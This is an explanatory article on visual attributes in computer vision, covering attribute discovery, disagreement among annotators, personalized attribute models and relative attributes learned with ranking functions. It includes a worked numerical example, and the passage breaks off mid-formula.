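# Nameable visual attributes as a shared language between people and vision models

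## What visual attributes are and why they were proposed as a shared language

A visual attribute is a property, such as "furry", "shiny" or "open", that people can see in an image and name with an ordinary word, and that a computer can learn to detect. Research on attributes in computer vision, the part of artificial intelligence that deals with images, grew quickly from about 2009. Attributes appealed to researchers because they offered a practical way for people and machines to share a vocabulary. If a person and a machine can both tell whether an animal is furry, the person can use the word to teach the machine about a new animal, and the machine can use it to describe a picture.

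*Relative Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) defines attributes as properties that are observable in images and that people have named. *Visual Attributes for Enhanced Human-Machine Communication* (Parikh, 2013) gives examples for materials (furry, metallic), spatial layouts (open, congested) and faces (young, female). Grauman's 2016 lecture slides, *Attributes*, extend the term to function, such as whether a floor is walkable or an object is brittle.

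Attributes describe an image at a level between pixel measurements and category labels. The measurements that software takes from pixels, such as the texture of a small patch, mean little to a person. Category labels, such as "beach", "car" or the name of a particular woman, identify a thing but leave out how one beach differs from another. Attributes also apply across categories. Rabbits and bears are both furry, so a detector for "furry" built from pictures of rabbits may be of some use on bears.

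### Some terms from machine learning

Software first turns each image into a *feature vector*, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises features such as colour, edges and texture. Parikh and Grauman used 512 numbers for each outdoor scene, and *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (Farhadi, Endres and colleagues, 2009) used 9,751 for each object.

A *linear classifier* multiplies each number in the feature vector x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b, which gives the score w·x + b. A "furry" classifier outputs yes when the score is above zero and no when it is below, and a score farther from zero is usually treated as more confident. Learning means finding good weights. The *support vector machine*, the standard method of the period, finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the positive and negative examples, while allowing some examples on the wrong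 side with a penalty. A variant that uses a *kernel* allows the boundary to curve.

A system learns its weights from *training images*. Researchers measure its accuracy on separate *test images*, because a system can do well on images it has already processed without having learned anything general. Labelling training images takes time and money (Biswas and Parikh, 2013). One way to save both is *active learning*, in which the system selects the image that a person should label next. A *vision-language model* is a later kind of system that learns from images and text together. It can score how well a phrase fits an image, or answer a question about the image in words.

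### Labels in, labels out

In about 2009, people and recognition systems exchanged little more than labels. A person labeled each training image ("this is a horse", "this is not"), and the trained system returned a label for each new one. Parikh's *Beyond Mindless Labeling* compares this kind of teaching to Morse code.

One scene classifier shows how little people and vision models could communicate through category labels alone. *Modeling the shape of the scene* (Oliva and Torralba, 2001) used photographs from eight outdoor categories, and its project page reports results for a support vector machine trained on 100 images of each. The classifier was right 83.7 per cent of the time on average, but it labelled 12 per cent of the coasts as open country and 13 per cent of the open country as coast. Someone who noticed such a mistake could supply the correct label or collect more photographs,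 but could not tell the system what was wrong with its answer, and the output "open country" did not show what had caused the error. The paper's own model already offered words for a fuller exchange, since it described scenes by perceptual dimensions that included naturalness and openness. Both reappeared as attributes ten years later.

### The first uses

In *Learning Visual Attributes* (2007), Ferrari and Zisserman built detectors for qualities such as red, striped and spotted. Their method divides an image into segments of uniform colour or texture. It recognises red from the appearance of a single segment, and stripes from pairs of neighbouring, nearly parallel segments of similar area, whichever two colours alternate. They collected training pictures by searching Google Images for the attribute's name, so many of the "positive" pictures did not contain the attribute. Most of the surface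 in the pictures for "red" was white. The method still learned red, because it selected what distinguished these pictures from a negative set, and white was common in both.

Two years later, Farhadi and colleagues proposed shifting the goal of recognition from naming objects to describing them. They chose 64 attributes of shape, parts and material, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to mark which ones applied to roughly 12,000 objects from twenty categories. They then tested their attribute detectors on twelve other categories, including carriages and centaurs. A system limited to the labels "horse" and "person" cannot label a centaur correctly, but one that detects attributes can at least report a head, a torso and legs.

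Using predicted attributes hardly improved the naming of familiar objects. A linear support vector machine named 59.4 per cent correctly with predicted attributes as its input and 58.5 per cent with the ordinary features, which Farhadi and colleagues concede is little evidence of a benefit. But the attributes made new kinds of output possible. The system could report that an expected attribute was absent, as when an aeroplane had no visible wing, and 68.2 per cent of 752 such reports were correct. It could also report unexpected attributes, but only 47.3 per cent of 951 such reports were correct. In one error, it labelled a bicycle's handlebar a "horn".

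*Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) describes a system that recognises object categories without any training images of them. The system learned attributes from images of some animals, then recognised other animals from a person's description of them. This is called zero-shot learning. The paper proposed it because the world contains tens of thousands of object categories, and labelled image collections existed for very few.

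*Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) used attributes for a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The researchers trained 65 classifiers for attributes of faces, including sex, age, hair, expression and even lighting, and compared the two photographs by their attribute scores. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of news photographs, this cut the error rate of the best earlier method by about 24 per cent. But they also noted that many cues to identity are hard to describe concisely, so they built a second set of classifiers that didn't need descriptive words. Each of these "simile" classifiers measures how closely part of a face resembles the same part of a particular reference person's face. The similes cut the error rate by about 26 per cent, and the two sets together cut it by about 32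 per cent. The attribute words evidently left out information that a machine could use, even though everyday language is rich in words for faces.

### Four collections of images

Much of the later work reuses the same few datasets. Lampert and colleagues assembled one of them, Animals with Attributes. It has 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, according to *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), the dataset's page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Each kind has values for 85 attributes, taken from an older cognitive science table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. Because the values describe the kind of animal rather than the individual picture, a photograph of a bear's head still has the table's values for the paws.

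Oliva and Torralba's Outdoor Scene Recognition collection has 2,688 images in Parikh and Grauman's version. Its eight categories are coast, forest, highway, inside city, mountain, open country, street and tall building. Parikh and Grauman described them with six attributes, including "natural" and "open". The Public Figures subset has eight well-known people and eleven attributes, such as "smiling" and "chubby". It has 800 images according to Parikh and Grauman's paper, but 772 according to their poster on the same work (Parikh and Grauman, 2011). They drew the subset from a Columbia University database of 58,797 images of 200 people.

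The fourth collection, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (CUB), by Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), contains 11,788 images of 200 bird species. Its 312 yes-or-no attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has fifteen options. Mechanical Turk workers judged the attributes for each image separately, and Wah and colleagues warn that these judgements are more subjective and error-prone than species labels.

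### Attributes as a channel of communication

Most of this early work used attributes to improve recognition or to achieve it with less data. Parikh focused on communication between people and machines. Parikh argued that computer vision took little from people beyond coarse labels, even though it tries to reproduce human visual ability. People also got little information from the systems, which failed without warning or explanation. Parikh notes that operators leave some technologies unused because they don't trust them, even where these outperform people. An imperfect system can still be useful if its users know where it fails. In Parikh's view, attributes suit communication in both directions because they are *visual*, so a machine can detect them, and *semantic*, so a person can understand them.

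Parikh sorts the possible uses by whether the human or the machine communicates, and by whether the human is a user who wants something from the system or a supervisor who trains it. Four of the six uses each fill one cell of the resulting two-by-two grid.

| | Human as user | Human as supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Human communicates | Image search: a missing brother is fuller-faced than the boy in this photograph | Installing domain knowledge: polar bears are white and larger than rabbits |
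| Machine communicates | Characterising failure modes: recognition may fail if the image is blurry or the face is not frontal | Interpretable models: this is a polar bear because the animal is white and furry |

The fifth use is active and interactive learning, in which the system and its supervisor communicate in both directions. For example, the system might ask whether a picture is too natural to be an alley. The sixth, which Parikh calls "reading between the lines", is drawing inferences from what a user leaves unsaid. Someone who asks for a white, furry dog probably does not want one that is barking viciously, because people tend to mention such a striking property when they want it.

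The paper outlines a short research programme and reports no new experiments. Its grid shows where a shared vocabulary could help, but each cell needs separate evidence, because a word that works well for search may still make a poor explanation.

### Three conditions

To work as a shared language, an attribute must be more than detectable and understandable. A machine must be able to detect it reliably, its name must mean the same thing to people and the machine, and the model's output must depend on it.

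Classifiers recognise some attributes much more accurately than others. Kumar and colleagues' classifiers were right about 95 per cent of the time for "smiling" and "frowning", but only 64 per cent for "wavy hair" and 67 per cent for "round jaw", even though English speakers understand these words. Grauman lists the accuracy of attribute models first among the open challenges and calls it crucial to success.

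It is harder to check that a detector and a person mean the same thing by a word, because a detector can give the right answers for the wrong reason. Farhadi and colleagues examined this problem with "wheel". In a training set of cars, buses, trains and motorbikes, metal surrounds every wheel, so a classifier trained to detect "wheel" may learn to detect "metallic" instead. It would still score well on similar images but fail on a wooden carriage. The correlation between the true labels for "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71 in their training collection but only 0.17 in a new collection, where the predictions of the two classifiers still correlated at 0.56. When Farhadi and colleagues restricted each classifier to features that work within a category, such as those that separate cars with visible wheels from cars without, the correlation between predictions fell to 0.28, much closer to the true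 0.17. People do not always agree with each other either, and two Mechanical Turk workers gave the same attribute label about 84 per cent of the time.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, regard the mismatch as general. They start from the premise that people and machines form different concepts, and expect that even concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ on careful inspection. They propose coining new words, partly because a familiar label tempts researchers to assume that the machine's concept is the human one. They write mainly about language models, and they illustrate their premise more than they prove it. Still, the wheel that meant "metallic" is a measured instance of it in vision, and is a reason to test a shared word on unfamiliar images before relying on it.

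An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what the output actually depended on. Suppose one classifier computes "polar bear" directly from the image features and a separate one detects "white". Both outputs may be correct, but the explanation "polar bear because it is white" may still be false, because the first classifier may not have relied on whiteness. For the same reason, a person who corrected the "white" score would not change the answer "polar bear". Kumar and colleagues' attribute-based method avoids this problem because its final classifier receives only the attribute scores of the two faces, and concept bottleneck models later made a similar arrangement their defining feature. Even in these systems, as in the wheel example, a score for wavy hair may instead reflect something that merely accompanied wavy hair in the training photographs.

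## Choosing attributes that people can name and machines can detect

Before a system can learn attributes, someone has to choose its *attribute vocabulary*, the fixed list of attributes that it can detect and people can use with it. In *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) pointed out that two requirements for this list appear to conflict. The attributes should be *nameable*, so that people can notice them and put a word to them, and *discriminative*, so that they help tell the categories of interest apart.

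A linear classifier splits images into two groups at a *hyperplane*, the boundary where its score equals zero. A hyperplane is the counterpart of a straight line in a space of many dimensions. A computer can generate any number of such splits and keep the ones that separate the categories well, but a good split may have no name. One of Parikh and Grauman's splits put elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other, and people found no obvious word for the difference. People can also name attributes that a computer is unable to detect. "Long-necked" describes giraffes well, but a system whose only features are counts of colours has no measurement of necks to learn from.

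### Starting from words

Most researchers at the time wrote the list of attributes themselves or took it from an expert source, as in Animals with Attributes and CUB. People can understand such lists, but each new subject needs a new expert, and the image features may not be able to separate the categories by the listed attributes. A suitable reference book may not exist either. Maji (2012) notes in *Discovering a Lexicon of Parts and Attributes* that someone with a collection of passenger planes may find only a field guide to military ones.

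Shopping websites are a cheaper source of attribute names. Berg, Berg and Shih (2010), in *Automatic Attribute Discovery and Characterization from Noisy Web Data*, collected 37,795 pictures of shoes, handbags, earrings and ties with their sales descriptions. They treated every string of up to four words that occurred more than 200 times as a possible attribute. For each string, they trained a classifier to separate pictures whose descriptions contained it from the rest, then ranked the strings by the classifier's average precision on pictures held back from training. "Front platform" scored 95 per cent and "stiletto" 91 per cent, while "pretty" scored 41 per cent and "appeal" 40 per cent.

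To check this ranking, Berg and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked terms for each type of product and asked Mechanical Turk workers to learn them from example pictures and apply them to new pictures. The workers' results matched the ranking's division into visual and non-visual terms in 70 per cent of cases for shoes, 80 per cent for earrings and handbags, and 90 per cent for ties.

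The ranking favours words that a machine can detect, but it only includes words that sellers use. Berg and colleagues merged terms that carried the same visual information, which put "stiletto" in a group with "sexy", "traction" and "fabulous". Parikh and Grauman objected that web text rarely mentions the most obvious properties. Few people would write next to a picture that a highway is man-made or that a television is rectangular. A detectable word may also be useless for telling the categories apart, because the method doesn't test for that.

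Maji instead showed each worker two pictures of the same kind of object and asked for five differences, each written in a form such as "red rudder vs. blue rudder". Words that appear on both sides of the "vs." tend to name parts, and words that differ tend to name properties, so a statistical model could sort the answers into parts, properties and the links between them.

Asking workers to compare two images favours discriminative attributes, because workers can only report a difference when there is one. If a fraction p of the images has an attribute, two images drawn at random differ in it with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is highest, at one half, when half the images have the attribute. If only 1 per cent of the images have it, about one pair in 50 differs.

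Maji collected answers for 1,600 pairs drawn from 200 bird photographs, one per species. Workers mentioned beak size most often, followed by tail length. Their answers covered six of the twelve bird parts that the dataset's creators had chosen. The missing parts included the crown and the nape, which people who aren't birdwatchers seldom treat as separate from the head. Workers also compared the birds with familiar ones such as sparrows, ducks and crows, and these comparisons resemble Kumar and colleagues' similes for faces. Because Maji's method doesn't use image features, it can find attributes that an automatic search would miss, but it doesn't show whether a machine could detect them.

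### Starting from splits

Parikh and Grauman reversed the order. Their system first finds a way to split the images that would help it classify them, then asks a person whether the split has a name. It needs only training images with category labels, and the person doesn't have to be an expert.

1. A category classifier labels the training images using only the outputs of the attributes named so far. The system records the results in a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often images of each category receive each label.
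2. The system treats this table as a network, in which a strong link between two categories means that the classifier often confuses them. *Normalized cuts*, a method for dividing a network where its links are weak, groups the categories into clusters. The system starts with the cluster that has the most confusion inside it.
3. *Max-margin clustering* divides the images in that cluster of categories into two groups. It works like a support vector machine without labels, searching for the division that leaves the widest gap. The system then moves all images of a category to the side where most of them fell, and trains an ordinary support vector machine on the two tidied groups. The resulting hyperplane is the candidate attribute.
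4. A *nameability model* estimates how likely it is that the candidate has a name. If the estimate is too low, the system discards the candidate and turns to the next cluster.
5. Otherwise the system shows the annotator a collage of 45 training images, in three rows and fifteen columns, that runs from one side of the hyperplane to the other.
6. The annotator types a name for whatever changes across the collage, or rejects the candidate.
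7. A named candidate joins the vocabulary. The system applies it to all the training images, retrains the category classifier and updates the nameability model.

The rounds continue until the annotator runs out of time or the vocabulary is large enough. In the first round, the system clusters all the categories at once because there are no attributes yet, and so no confusions to work from.

The collage has to show one property changing while everything else stays much the same. To leave out extreme cases, the system uses the range of distances from the hyperplane that covers 95 per cent of the training images. It divides this range into fifteen equal bins and picks from each the three images closest to the median in all other dimensions.

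The nameability model is based on Parikh and Grauman's guess that nameable hyperplanes occupy only part of the space of possible hyperplanes. Each point in this space is a list of numbers, a hyperplane's weights w and its constant b. They described the nameable part with a *mixture of probabilistic principal component analysers*. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which a cloud of points varies most. The probabilistic version turns those directions into a probability distribution, and a mixture combines several such distributions to fit a cloud with a more complicated shape. Parikh and Grauman used five, each with three dimensions. The model gives the probability that this mixture would generate a new hyperplane's numbers, and the system shows the annotator only candidates whose probability is above a threshold.

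A model built from the attributes an annotator has already accepted could keep proposing similar ones. Parikh and Grauman expected the second step to counter this, because it chooses each new candidate to help separate categories that the existing attributes still confuse. They also didn't use the nameability model until the annotator had named at least three attributes.

### What people could name

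The experiments used the eight outdoor scene categories and eight animals from Animals with Attributes: elephant, giant panda, giraffe, gorilla, leopard, lion, polar bear and sheep. For both sets, Parikh and Grauman computed two kinds of features, Gist (Oliva and Torralba's description of an image's overall layout) and colour histograms. They simulated the rounds rather than running the system live. To do this, they generated a split for every possible group of two or more of the eight categories, which makes 2⁸ − 8 − 1 = 247 splits for each dataset and kind of feature, and collected people's answers to all of them in advance.

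Twenty Mechanical Turk workers looked at each collage, named the property that changed from left to right, and rated how obvious it was, from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). The instructions ruled out names of objects, scenes and animals. Parikh and Grauman counted a split as nameable if its average rating was above 3. Workers rated the property "somewhat obvious" or "obvious" in 76 per cent of their answers.

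The ratings measure how confident the workers were, not whether they gave the same name. For the 50 most obvious splits, about 12 of the 20 workers on average gave the same word, and for the 50 subtlest, about 6 did. Parikh and Grauman stress that their method doesn't need agreement, since each annotator may choose whatever words suit the purpose. That is reasonable when one person builds a vocabulary for their own use, but a second user has to understand the first one's words. Even for the most obvious splits, about 8 of the 20 workers chose a different word, although some of these were presumably near-synonyms.

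Some names also fail to describe what the classifier measures. Workers described animal splits as "gloomy", "unfriendly" and "endangered", and they named one split in the colour features "long-neck". A colour histogram contains no information about necks, so the classifier must have used colours that giraffes in the training pictures happened to have. Like the "wheel" that meant "metallic", the name would fail on unfamiliar cases, such as a long-necked animal of another colour.

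The results supported Parikh and Grauman's guess about hyperplanes. For both datasets and both kinds of feature, the nameability model did significantly better than chance at predicting which splits people would find obvious. Simulated annotators accepted more proposals from the system with this model than from a version that proposed the most discriminative split each time. The system with the model therefore gathered more named attributes in the same number of rounds, and it also classified new images more accurately.

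The category classifier was even more accurate when it could use every split the search had found, including those without names. Parikh and Grauman regard this gap as a tradeoff for being able to describe images in words. Part of the gap may arise because the unrestricted classifier has more splits to use after the same number of rounds.

They then compared their attributes with hand-made lists of the same length. For the animals, they drew the list at random from the dataset's expert attributes, using only the 54 that differ among the eight animals. The discovered attributes gave more accurate results with both kinds of feature. For the scenes, the hand-made list was six properties from Oliva and Torralba's work: natural, open, perspective, size, diagonal plane and depth. The discovered attributes did better again with colour features, but the hand-made list did better with Gist features,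 which Oliva and Torralba had designed to capture exactly those properties. An expert's list can therefore work very well if the features have been matched to it.

Whole-image attributes such as "congested" suit scenes, but bird species often differ only in a part such as the belly or beak. Duan, Parikh and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering Localized Attributes for Fine-grained Recognition*, extended the approach to parts of images. Each round started with the two species whose descriptions under the current attributes were most similar. The method divided each picture into regions of different sizes, usually 100 to 150, and picked one region per picture. The picked regions had to be similar in appearance and position across pictures of one species, and different from the regions in pictures of the other. Ten workers then named the part, such as "belly", and described it with a word such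 as "white". Another model, trained on earlier answers, proposed candidates that people were likely to find meaningful, based mainly on how consistently the regions fell on the same part of the animal.

Duan and colleagues tested the method on butterflies and on three subsets of CUB with five or ten species each, because covering all 200 species would have required about a million answers. On the birds, classification was more accurate with the discovered attributes than with CUB's expert list, which lacked some of them, such as "sharp bill". Duan and colleagues treat the accuracy of an unrestricted set of candidates as an upper bound. The individual detectors were unreliable. On test sets where guessing would score 50 per cent, they reached 83.3 per cent for "red eye", 71.2 per cent for "blue wing" and only 60.3 per cent for "orange leg".

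A list of attributes may not be enough to tell classes apart, even if every attribute is detected perfectly. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attribute labels that people had given to each CUB image, instead of on the output of detectors. The best classifier identified the species in 37.5 per cent of test images. This is far better than the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing among 200 species, but models that work from the images commonly exceed 70 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues do not regard 37.5 per cent as a strict limit, because the labels contain errors and a yes-or-no label discards differences of degree. Language models have made it easy to write much longer lists, but these can still leave out differences that nobody has put into words.

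### One word, several meanings

People may also use the same word but apply it to different images. In *Interactive Image Search with Attribute-based Guidance and Personalization*, Kovashka and Grauman show a shoe that five viewers confidently labelled formal and five others just as confidently labelled not formal. Researchers usually took the majority's label and treated the rest as noise. In *Attribute Adaptation for Personalized Image Search* (2013), Kovashka and Grauman argued that such differences are often real, and proposed learning a separate model of an attribute for each user.

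A single user won't label enough images to train a good classifier from nothing. The method therefore begins with a shared model, trained on the majority's labels, and adjusts it. If w₀ stands for the shared model's weights, the user's weights w minimise

½‖w − w₀‖² + C·E(w),

where E(w) measures how badly w fits the user's own labels and C sets how much those labels count. The first term keeps w close to w₀ unless the user's labels give a reason to move. In this way a model of "feminine" could adapt to a user who found flat dark shoes more feminine than dark shoes with high heels. Kovashka and Grauman report that 12 to 40 labels per user were enough for much higher accuracy than either the shared model or a model trained on the user's labels alone.

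In *Discovering Attribute Shades of Meaning with the Crowd*, Kovashka and Grauman (2015) selected twelve attributes of shoes and scenes that seemed open to interpretation. About 195 workers per attribute each labelled 50 images. All read the same dictionary definition but saw no example pictures, and they still interpreted the attributes differently. One worker accepted a large hall as an "open area" because it was roomy, and another rejected it because it had walls. Some workers counted a printed pattern on a boot as ornament, and others counted only items added to the boot.

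Kovashka and Grauman suspected that people fall into a limited number of groups, each using its own "shade" of a word's meaning. They arranged the labels for one attribute in a table L, with a row for each worker and a column for each image. About four fifths of the cells were empty. They approximated L by a product AᵀI, where A holds 50 numbers for each worker and I holds 50 for each image. A worker's numbers represent how much unnamed visual cues influence that person's labels, so workers with similar numbers probably judge by similar cues. For "open", one group might look at the toe of a shoe and another at the heel. The method clusters the workers by these numbers, usually into five to ten groups, takes a majority vote on the labels within each group and adapts the shared model to each group's majority labels.

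The test was to predict each person's labels for new images, with about ten labels per person available for training. The table gives the percentage correct for five of the twelve attributes, chosen to show the range of results. The last row is the plain average of Kovashka and Grauman's figures for all twelve.

| Attribute | One shared model | User's labels only | Adapted to the user | Adapted to the user's group |
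|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (shoes) | 66.5 | 65.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Modern | 51.2 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| Ornate | 56.4 | 59.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| Brown | 69.5 | 61.9 | 68.5 | 70.9 |
| Rustic | 66.7 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 64.9 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 68.3 |

Adapting to the individual user raised accuracy by about two percentage points on average. It helped most with "open" and "modern", and slightly reduced accuracy for "brown". Adapting to the group raised accuracy by about three and a half points and was the best method for all twelve attributes, probably because it uses labels from many people with similar views. Kovashka and Grauman chose words that people are likely to disagree about, so the gain for a less disputed word like "striped" would probably be smaller. No method reached 80 per cent accuracy on any attribute, so a system that has learned what a user means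 by a word would still often misjudge whether an image fits it.

Such errors accumulate when a person uses several words at once. In another test with shoes, Kovashka and Grauman counted how often a model matched a user on every word in a query. With two words, the shared model matched 50.1 per cent of the time and the group models 53.3 per cent. With five words, the figures fell to 18.8 and 21.8 per cent.

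Newer datasets suggest that disagreement isn't limited to words like "formal". *Bongard-RWR+*, a 2025 collection of visual puzzles, needed pictures that clearly showed one of two opposing concepts. Two expert annotators marked which concept, if either, each computer-generated picture showed. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Kappa is (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. It equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. A score of 0.64 is respectable, but the annotators were experts with only three options, judging pictures made to show a particular concept.

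In *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for the visual explanations of multimodal language models, three reviewers judged whether automatically produced concept annotations were correct. Their rate of agreement was 0.868 for textures, materials and shapes, 0.801 for objects, 0.735 for scenes, and 0.685 for simple properties such as colours and edges. *VIGOR* attributes the lowest rate to the way colours and edges can spread diffusely over a picture. The rates are not corrected for chance, and they measure agreement about suggested annotations, which may be easier to reach than agreement among people who label from scratch.

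Only one worker labelled each CUB image, so the labels cannot show how far people agree about birds. Many later projects replace these labels with a majority vote for each species, which gives every picture of a species the same attributes. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two sets of labels match in about 82 per cent of cases, and in only about 84 per cent when they kept just the labels workers were most certain of. Some mismatches are workers' mistakes, as when someone marked attributes of the body and tail in a picture that shows only a head. Others may arise because the legs are hidden in a photograph, or because a female looks different from most of the photographed birds of its species. A model trained on the species labels learns to report "red legs" even when the legs are hidden, if the species usually has them, whereas a person looking at the picture would use the words only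 for visible legs.

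## Relative attributes and how they are learned

Many attributes come in degrees, so people can disagree about whether one applies even when they understand the word the same way. Parikh and Grauman illustrate this with a photograph of the actor Hugh Laurie half-smiling. People asked to label it "smiling" or "not smiling" would probably disagree, because each would have to decide how much of a smile is enough. But they could all agree that he is smiling less than Scarlett Johansson in another photograph and more than Jared Leto in a third.

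A *relative attribute* is an attribute treated as a matter of degree, so that images or categories can be compared ("furrier than"). People can agree on a comparison more easily than on a yes-or-no label because they don't need a cut-off for what counts as furry. A rating from 1 to 10 would be harder, since people would have to agree on what a 6 looks like. Yes-or-no labels still suit attributes such as "has a head" or "spotted".

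Yes-or-no labels can also hide differences between categories. In Parikh and Grauman's data on outdoor scenes, the categories tall building, inside city and street have the same yes-or-no values for all six attributes. Comparisons separate them, because tall buildings show more perspective than streets, and streets show more than inside-city scenes.

*Relative Attributes for Enhanced Human-Machine Communication* (Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues, 2012) describes four uses for such comparisons: teaching a system a category without training images, describing pictures, refining an image search and correcting a classifier. All four require a system to estimate how strongly an image shows an attribute.

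### Learning a score from comparisons

For each attribute, Parikh and Grauman's system learns a *ranking function* that scores how strongly an image shows the attribute. The system learns this function from *ordered pairs*, in which one image shows the attribute more strongly than the other, and *similar pairs*, in which both images show it about equally.

The score is the weighted sum w·x. It doesn't need the constant b used in a linear classifier, because adding b would shift every score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged. For the same reason, a score of 1.5 for "smiling" is meaningful only in comparison with another image's score.

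Ideally, w would satisfy as many of the comparisons as possible. Finding such a w is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Parikh and Grauman therefore adapted a method that Thorsten Joachims had developed for ranking web pages. It lets the ranking function miss some comparisons, but at a cost. It chooses w to minimise

½‖w‖² + λ(Σξᵢⱼ² + Σγᵢⱼ²)

under these conditions:

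- w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ for every ordered pair in which image i shows the attribute more strongly than image j;
- |w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ| ≤ γᵢⱼ for every similar pair;
- ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and γᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

For an ordered pair, the stronger image should score at least 1 more than the weaker one. The *slack* ξ is the amount by which the gap falls short of 1. A slack between 0 and 1 means that the order is right but the scores are too close, and a slack above 1 means that the order is wrong. For a similar pair, the two scores should be equal, and γ is the size of the gap between them. Squaring these amounts penalizes one large error more than several small errors with the same total.

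The term ½‖w‖² is half the sum of the squared weights. It keeps the weights small, which stops the system from widening the gaps just by multiplying every weight by a large number. The constant λ sets how much errors count compared with the size of the weights.

### A worked example

Suppose each image has only two features, with A = (3, 1), B = (2, 2) and C = (0, 1). People judge that A shows the attribute more strongly than B, and B more strongly than C.

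The weights w = (0.5, 0) use only the first feature. They give A a score of 1.5, B a score of 1 and C a score of 0, so the order is right. The gap between B and C is 1, so its slack is 0. The gap between A and B is only 0.5, so its slack is 0.5. The objective is ½ × 0.5² + λ × 0.5² = 0.125 + 0.25λ.

A better w also uses the second feature, giving it a negative weight because B has more of it than A. With w = (2/3, −1/3), both gaps are exactly 1 and both slacks are 0. These weights are larger, so the objective is 0.278 whatever the value of λ. This is an improvement on the first w if λ is above about 0.61. When λ is 1, the best possible w lies between the two:

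| Weights w | Scores of A, B, C | Slack for A and B | Slack for B and C | Objective when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1.50, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.375 |
| (0.67, −0.33) | 1.67, 0.67, −0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.278 |
| (0.59, −0.24) | 1.53, 0.71, −0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.235 |

The best w leaves two small slacks because removing them would require larger weights. As λ grows, the objective penalizes slack more heavily and the solution moves towards (2/3, −1/3).

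### Why a classifier's score is not enough

A yes-or-no classifier for "smiling" gives each image a score that could be used to rank the images, but its training only requires positive examples to fall on one side of a boundary and negative examples on the other. Suppose A and B are labelled "smiling" and C is labelled "not smiling". The weights (1, 2) give A, B and C scores of 5, 6 and 2. A cut-off at 3.5 separates the labels perfectly, but B scores higher than A, and the labels don't show that this order is wrong. The score is also usually treated as a measure of confidence that the person is smiling, which may be very high even for a faint smile.

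Parikh and Grauman compared scores from ranking functions with scores from classifiers on pairs of images held out of training. The ranking functions put 89 per cent of the scene pairs and 82 per cent of the face pairs in the right order, compared with 80 and 67 per cent for the classifiers. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

The test was narrow because each dataset had only eight categories and one colleague supplied all the orderings. The colleague ordered categories, not individual pictures, and Parikh and Grauman applied each ordering to every image. Because the colleague ranked the singer Miley Cyrus above Leto for "smiling", every picture of Cyrus counted as smiling more than every picture of Leto, whatever their expressions. The test pairs used the same orderings, so a ranking function could do well by learning what Cyrus looks like instead of what a smile looks like. The results show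 that ranking functions reproduce an order of categories better than classifier scores do, but they are weak evidence that the functions can judge a half-smile in a particular photograph. Parikh and Grauman expected people to be more consistent when comparing images than when labelling them, but did not measure this.

### Comparing individual images

Wei-Lin Hsiao later tested the effect of training Parikh and Grauman's method on comparisons of individual images instead of categories. When training included all categories, the image comparisons raised accuracy in naming the category from 62.1 to 68.5 per cent for the outdoor scenes, and from 36.7 to 38.3 per cent for ten types of shoe. They helped most with attributes for which the categories have no clear order. When trained on category orderings alone, the system could not tell athletic shoes from sneakers, because the two had nearly the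 same place in every ordering.

Yu and Grauman (2014), in *Fine-Grained Visual Comparisons with Local Learning*, built a larger dataset of individual comparisons from about 50,000 catalogue pictures on the shoe-shopping site Zappos. Mechanical Turk workers judged which of two shoes was more "open", "pointy at the toe", "sporty" or "comfortable", or whether they were equal. Five workers judged each of 12,000 pairs. About 40 per cent of the pairs were judged equal.

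Yu and Grauman suspected that "equal" was sometimes an easy answer to a hard question. They sent 4,612 of the pairs judged "equal" back to workers, removed that option, and asked for a one-sentence reason for each choice. At least four of the five workers agreed, with above-average confidence, on 63 per cent of these pairs, compared with 66 per cent of the easier ones. If workers had chosen at random, at least four would have agreed on 37.5 per cent of pairs, even with no confidence requirement. People can therefore agree on many small differences, but far from all of them.

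A single ranking function handled small differences badly. Trained on the easier pairs, Parikh and Grauman's method correctly ordered 88 to 91 per cent of new easy pairs, depending on the attribute, but only 60 to 64 per cent of difficult ones. In an early trial with "formal", it put sneakers at one end and high heels at the other, but the order among similar high heels made no sense to Yu and Grauman. The function uses the same weights for every comparison, but the features that make a slipper look more comfortable than a high heel differ from those that make one high heel look more comfortable than another.

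People's judgements may not fit on a single scale. In one of Yu and Grauman's examples, an observer found shoe A more comfortable than B, and B more comfortable than C, but C more comfortable than A. No set of scores can reproduce this, because A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's.

Their solution, *local learning*, trains a new ranking function for every pair that someone wants to compare. It uses only the 100 training pairs most like the new one. If the new images are r and s and a training pair contains u and v, the distance between the pairs is

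min{d(r, u) × d(s, v), d(r, v) × d(s, u)}.

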